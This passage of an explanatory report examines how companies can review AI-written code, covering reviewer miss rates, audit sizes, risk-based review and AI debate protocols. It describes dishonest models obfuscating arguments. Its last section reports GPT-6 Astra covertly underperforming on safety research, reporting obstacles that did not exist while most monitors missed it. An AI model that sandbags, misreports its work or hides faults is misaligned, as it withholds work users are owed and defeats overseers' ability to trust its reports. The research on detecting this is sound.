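To keep the hours spent reading code at the previous year's level, Meta would have to leave about 68% of the lines to automatic review. RADAR, its automatic reviewer, handles changes of low to medium complexity, which may make up a much smaller share of all lines than of all changes. Some large groups at Meta had thousands of changes waiting for review.

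### Adding reviewers

The student evaluators in the 2024 experiment approved 47.9% of the trained model's wrong programs. Suppose three reviewers each approve wrong programs at that rate, and their mistakes are independent. If any one of them can block a program, they will together approve 0.479³, or 11%, of the wrong programs. If a majority vote decides instead, they will approve 47%.

Assuming that evaluators make mistakes independently is very optimistic. In the 2024 experiment, the evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.49 with whether a program was correct and at 0.63 with one another. If their mistakes had been independent, their verdicts would have correlated with one another at only about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49), so they evidently tended to misjudge the same programs.

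Now suppose that 20% of faults are invisible to every reviewer. To keep the average miss rate at 47.9%, each reviewer must miss about 35% of the other faults. Three reviewers together then miss about 23% of all faults, and adding more reviewers cannot bring the figure below 20%. The last column of the table assumes that each reviewer independently approves 95% of correct programs.

| Reviewers | Faults missed, independent mistakes | Faults missed, 20% invisible to all | Correct programs that all approve |
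|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 47.9% | 95% |
| 2 | 22.9% | 29.7% | 90% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 23.4% | 86% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 20.4% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 60% |

The 20% is an illustration, not a measurement. If it is roughly right, the fourth and fifth reviewers catch very few extra faults but reject many more correct programs.

Training on approval can also increase the share of faults that are invisible. If it removed three-quarters of the visible faults and none of the invisible ones, half of the remaining faults would be invisible, and three reviewers would miss 52% of all the remaining faults. Bowkis and colleagues point out that human reviewers share biases, and that models with the same weights and training data tend to make related mistakes. A company would therefore do better to add a different kind of check, such as a security specialist or a new set of tests, than another reviewer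 with the same background.

### Showing that serious faults are rare

A company that wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 changes has a serious fault needs to audit about 30,000 changes picked at random and find no serious faults. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of finding none in n changes would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 30,000.

OpenAI's contractors took a median of 50 minutes to review a short program. At that rate, the audit would take 25,000 hours, which is about a year's work for 14 people. A target of 1 in 100 would require reviewing only about 300 changes, which would take 250 hours.

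This calculation assumes that auditors find every serious fault. If they find only half, the company needs to audit twice as many changes, which would take 50,000 hours. It could estimate the share they find by planting known faults, although faults that survived training and review may be harder to spot than planted ones. If auditors can't see a certain kind of fault, a clean audit provides no evidence about how common it is.

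The number of audited changes needed doesn't depend on how many the company merges, which helps a company of Meta's size. But an audit's result holds only while the fault rate stays the same, so it may no longer apply when the company switches to a new coding model.

Code that meets the target can also easily fail such an audit. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, auditors who find every fault have a 78% chance of finding at least one in 30,000 changes. After finding one, they would need to review about 47,000 changes in total to support the same claim. For a 90% chance of finding none in 30,000, the true rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000.

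### Reading the riskiest changes

Companies can save hours by reviewing some changes more closely than others. In one example from Meta, a risk score flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. If one reviewer reads each flagged change and misses 47.9% of the faults, the company catches 31% of the harmful changes with a tenth of the reviews. One reviewer on every change would catch 52%.

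Having three independent reviewers read each flagged change would catch 53% and take less than a third as many reviews as having one reviewer read every change. If the three shared the blind spot shown in the table, they would catch 46%. The saving in hours is probably smaller than the saving in reviews, because risky changes may take longer to read.

The other 40% of harmful changes would merge unread. To show that serious faults are rare, a company therefore still has to audit some low-risk changes at random.

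### Two models and one disputed step

A critic model can show a reviewer where to look, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the criticism is right. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a second model responds to the criticism and a person judges the exchange.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a pull request. One model writes the code, and another claims that a function returns the wrong value for some input. The first model traces the function step by step. The second disputes a single step, which calls a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company's servers run a different version. A person can settle the argument by checking the version number, without reading the whole pull request.

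*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that the number of human judgements can stay constant as a task grows. In the simplest version, one model writes out every step of its work, another points to a step it says is wrong, and a person checks only that step. If the work contains a mistake and the second model can find it, one check is enough, whether the work has a hundred steps or a million.

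The proof has demanding assumptions. The first model must write out an argument that a person could in principle check in full, which for code would mean explaining how and why every piece works. Both models must also predict very accurately how people would judge each step. The 2023 paper allows people's answers to vary at random, but leaves open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions. That is a serious gap for code review, where shared mistakes are the main problem.

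When answers vary, the result also must not depend too much on small differences in judgement. The proof measures this dependence with a number K. If every answer's probability shifts by up to 1 percentage point, the probability of the final result can shift by at most K points. Human effort grows with K², so the method saves work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps.

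A constant number of judgements can still be very large. When K is 1, the published protocol requires roughly 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Proofs like this often use far larger numbers than are needed in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that a company could afford the reviewing.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) later gave a much smaller number for a narrower case. It showed that a judge can check a computation with a million logical operations by reading about 23 bits, assuming that the debaters are all-powerful and that each operation has a definite right answer the judge can look up.

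### Faults that neither model can find

Debate can fail when the second model can detect that an argument is wrong but can't find the error. A dishonest model can split an easy question into parts too hard to check. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose without prompting in debate experiments described in 2020.

In the 2025 protocol, the second model, Bob, gives each claim made by the first model, Alice, a probability of being true, and doesn't have to find the fault. Alice then has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither model can find the fault, Bob can give Alice's claims low probabilities, none of which she can reliably show to be unreasonable, so she loses. But Alice can also lose with a correct argument if it depends too delicately on its parts. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original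 main theorem.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler method with a stronger guarantee. In its example, a claim is true if most of the relevant research papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support don't support it, so Bob has a 96% chance of catching her by checking 11 of those papers at random. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one mistake could reverse the result, and Bob wins by showing that her argument is too sensitive.

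The saving grows when each piece of evidence needs evidence of its own. With 99 claims at each of five levels, a full review would take about 9.5 billion checks. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim at each level, he follows a false claim through all five levels about once in 1,024 tries. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses only people's verdicts and no other information about how they judge.

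Unfortunately, many arguments about code are sensitive to a single mistake. Suppose Alice claims that a program works because all 200 of its functions are correct. One wrong function makes the claim false, and Bob has only a 1 in 200 chance of picking it at random. If he can't tell which function is likely to be wrong, debate saves little reviewing. Alice could instead offer many overlapping tests, so that her argument holds even if one of them is wrong. But the tests may all miss the same bug, and Bowkis and colleagues note that existing debate methods don't handle related uncertainties well.

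Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two equally able models, at least one of them truthful. They show how a person could spot-check a single model instead. Their main method also works only if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong, so it has the same difficulty with a program that one bad line can break.

### Debates with human and model judges

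Experiments suggest that debate can help, but that much of the benefit may come from the criticism. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge solutions by stronger ones. On 976 programming-contest problems, they compared debate with a format in which the solver argued for its answer unopposed. Debate clearly improved the verdicts for one of three pairs of models. It also helped both pairs they tested on logic puzzles.

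Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Leaving out the later replies made no measurable difference. At least on problems like these, a company could therefore get most of the benefit more cheaply from one independent critique.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on unfamiliar facts about science and technology. Judges read debates of about 600 words, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About half had started with a false belief about the topic, and guessing would score 50%, so the debates corrected some mistakes but left many. When several people judged a debate and their votes were weighted, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of combining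 model judges significantly improved their accuracy, even with more judges, which is consistent with the models sharing mistakes.

### Is checking cheaper than writing?

Trębacz and colleagues argue that checking code can take less work than writing it, because writing a correct change often requires a wide search, while a few well-chosen guesses and tests may be enough to show that a change is wrong. In the low-computation test described earlier, OpenAI's reviewer used only a small fraction of the computation that went into writing the code.

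The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* argues the opposite, that models now produce complex solutions easily and checking them reliably has become the harder problem. One reason is that users often can't say everything they want until they see a program that gets it wrong.

The two claims are mostly about different kinds of checking. OpenAI measured how few resources a model needed to find faults that someone had already confirmed. The Qwen team is concerned with showing that a program does everything the user wants, which requires some confidence that no important fault remains.

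The answer also depends on whose time a company counts. Suppose a developer used to take five hours to write a change that a colleague reviewed in 50 minutes. If an agent now writes it in five minutes and the review still takes 50, reviewing takes ten times as long as writing instead of a sixth as long, although it is no harder than before. OpenAI's evidence supports using models to look for faults. For human reviewers, the Qwen team's conclusion seems closer to the truth, though its paper doesn't compare the effort of checking with that of writing.

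Open-source maintainers feel this imbalance strongly because they can't control how much code people send them. Suppose a maintainer has five hours a week for reviews and each review takes 50 minutes. The maintainer can finish six reviews a week, so if ten changes arrive each week, the backlog grows by about 200 a year. There is good evidence that AI-written contributions burden reviewers, but little evidence of how many hours maintainers lose.

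One remedy is to make code authors do more of the checking. *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* (ezyang, 2025) describes reviewing AI-assisted changes to PyTorch, a machine-learning library. ezyang thinks authors should understand the code and fix mechanical problems before asking for review, so that reviewers can concentrate on disagreements about how the system should work. If a proposed fix is hard to understand, ezyang has the model try again until the result is obviously correct.

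This saves reviewers time, and faults are easier to see in simple code. But retrying until code looks correct is also a form of selection on approval. An author who does this still needs tests or some other check that doesn't depend on how the code looks.

### Worse work that monitors mostly missed

More checking doesn't help if the checkers look for the wrong thing. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling users. Staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of these sessions as misaligned, according to the report, which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

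OpenAI then gave Astra pairs of coding tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, the code in each pair was technically the same except for the names, comments and documentation, which made one task look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and 16% in the other. Most of the gap remained when OpenAI excluded cases in which Astra openly refused or wrote in its reasoning that it would hold back.

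A reviewer who sees only the safety version can't easily detect this. The submitted code may contain no bug, and a model that completes 10% of a hard task looks much like one that finds the task difficult. Extra reviewers would have the same problem. Staff became suspicious partly because a project that had been stuck for days with Astra moved quickly once they switched to another model.

A comparison can take much less reviewing than a large audit when researchers know what to compare. Detecting a fall from 16% to 10% with 80% probability takes about 500 grading items in each version, if the items are independent. Items from the same task are probably related, so a real test would need more.

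OpenAI doesn't know exactly why the gap arose. It considers excessive caution the simplest explanation and found no evidence that the model was deliberately obstructing safety research. The gap was close to zero early in reinforcement learning and grew to six percentage points. In some tests, one of the graders used in that training gave higher scores to responses that quietly did less than to either open refusals or complete answers, but OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the gap.
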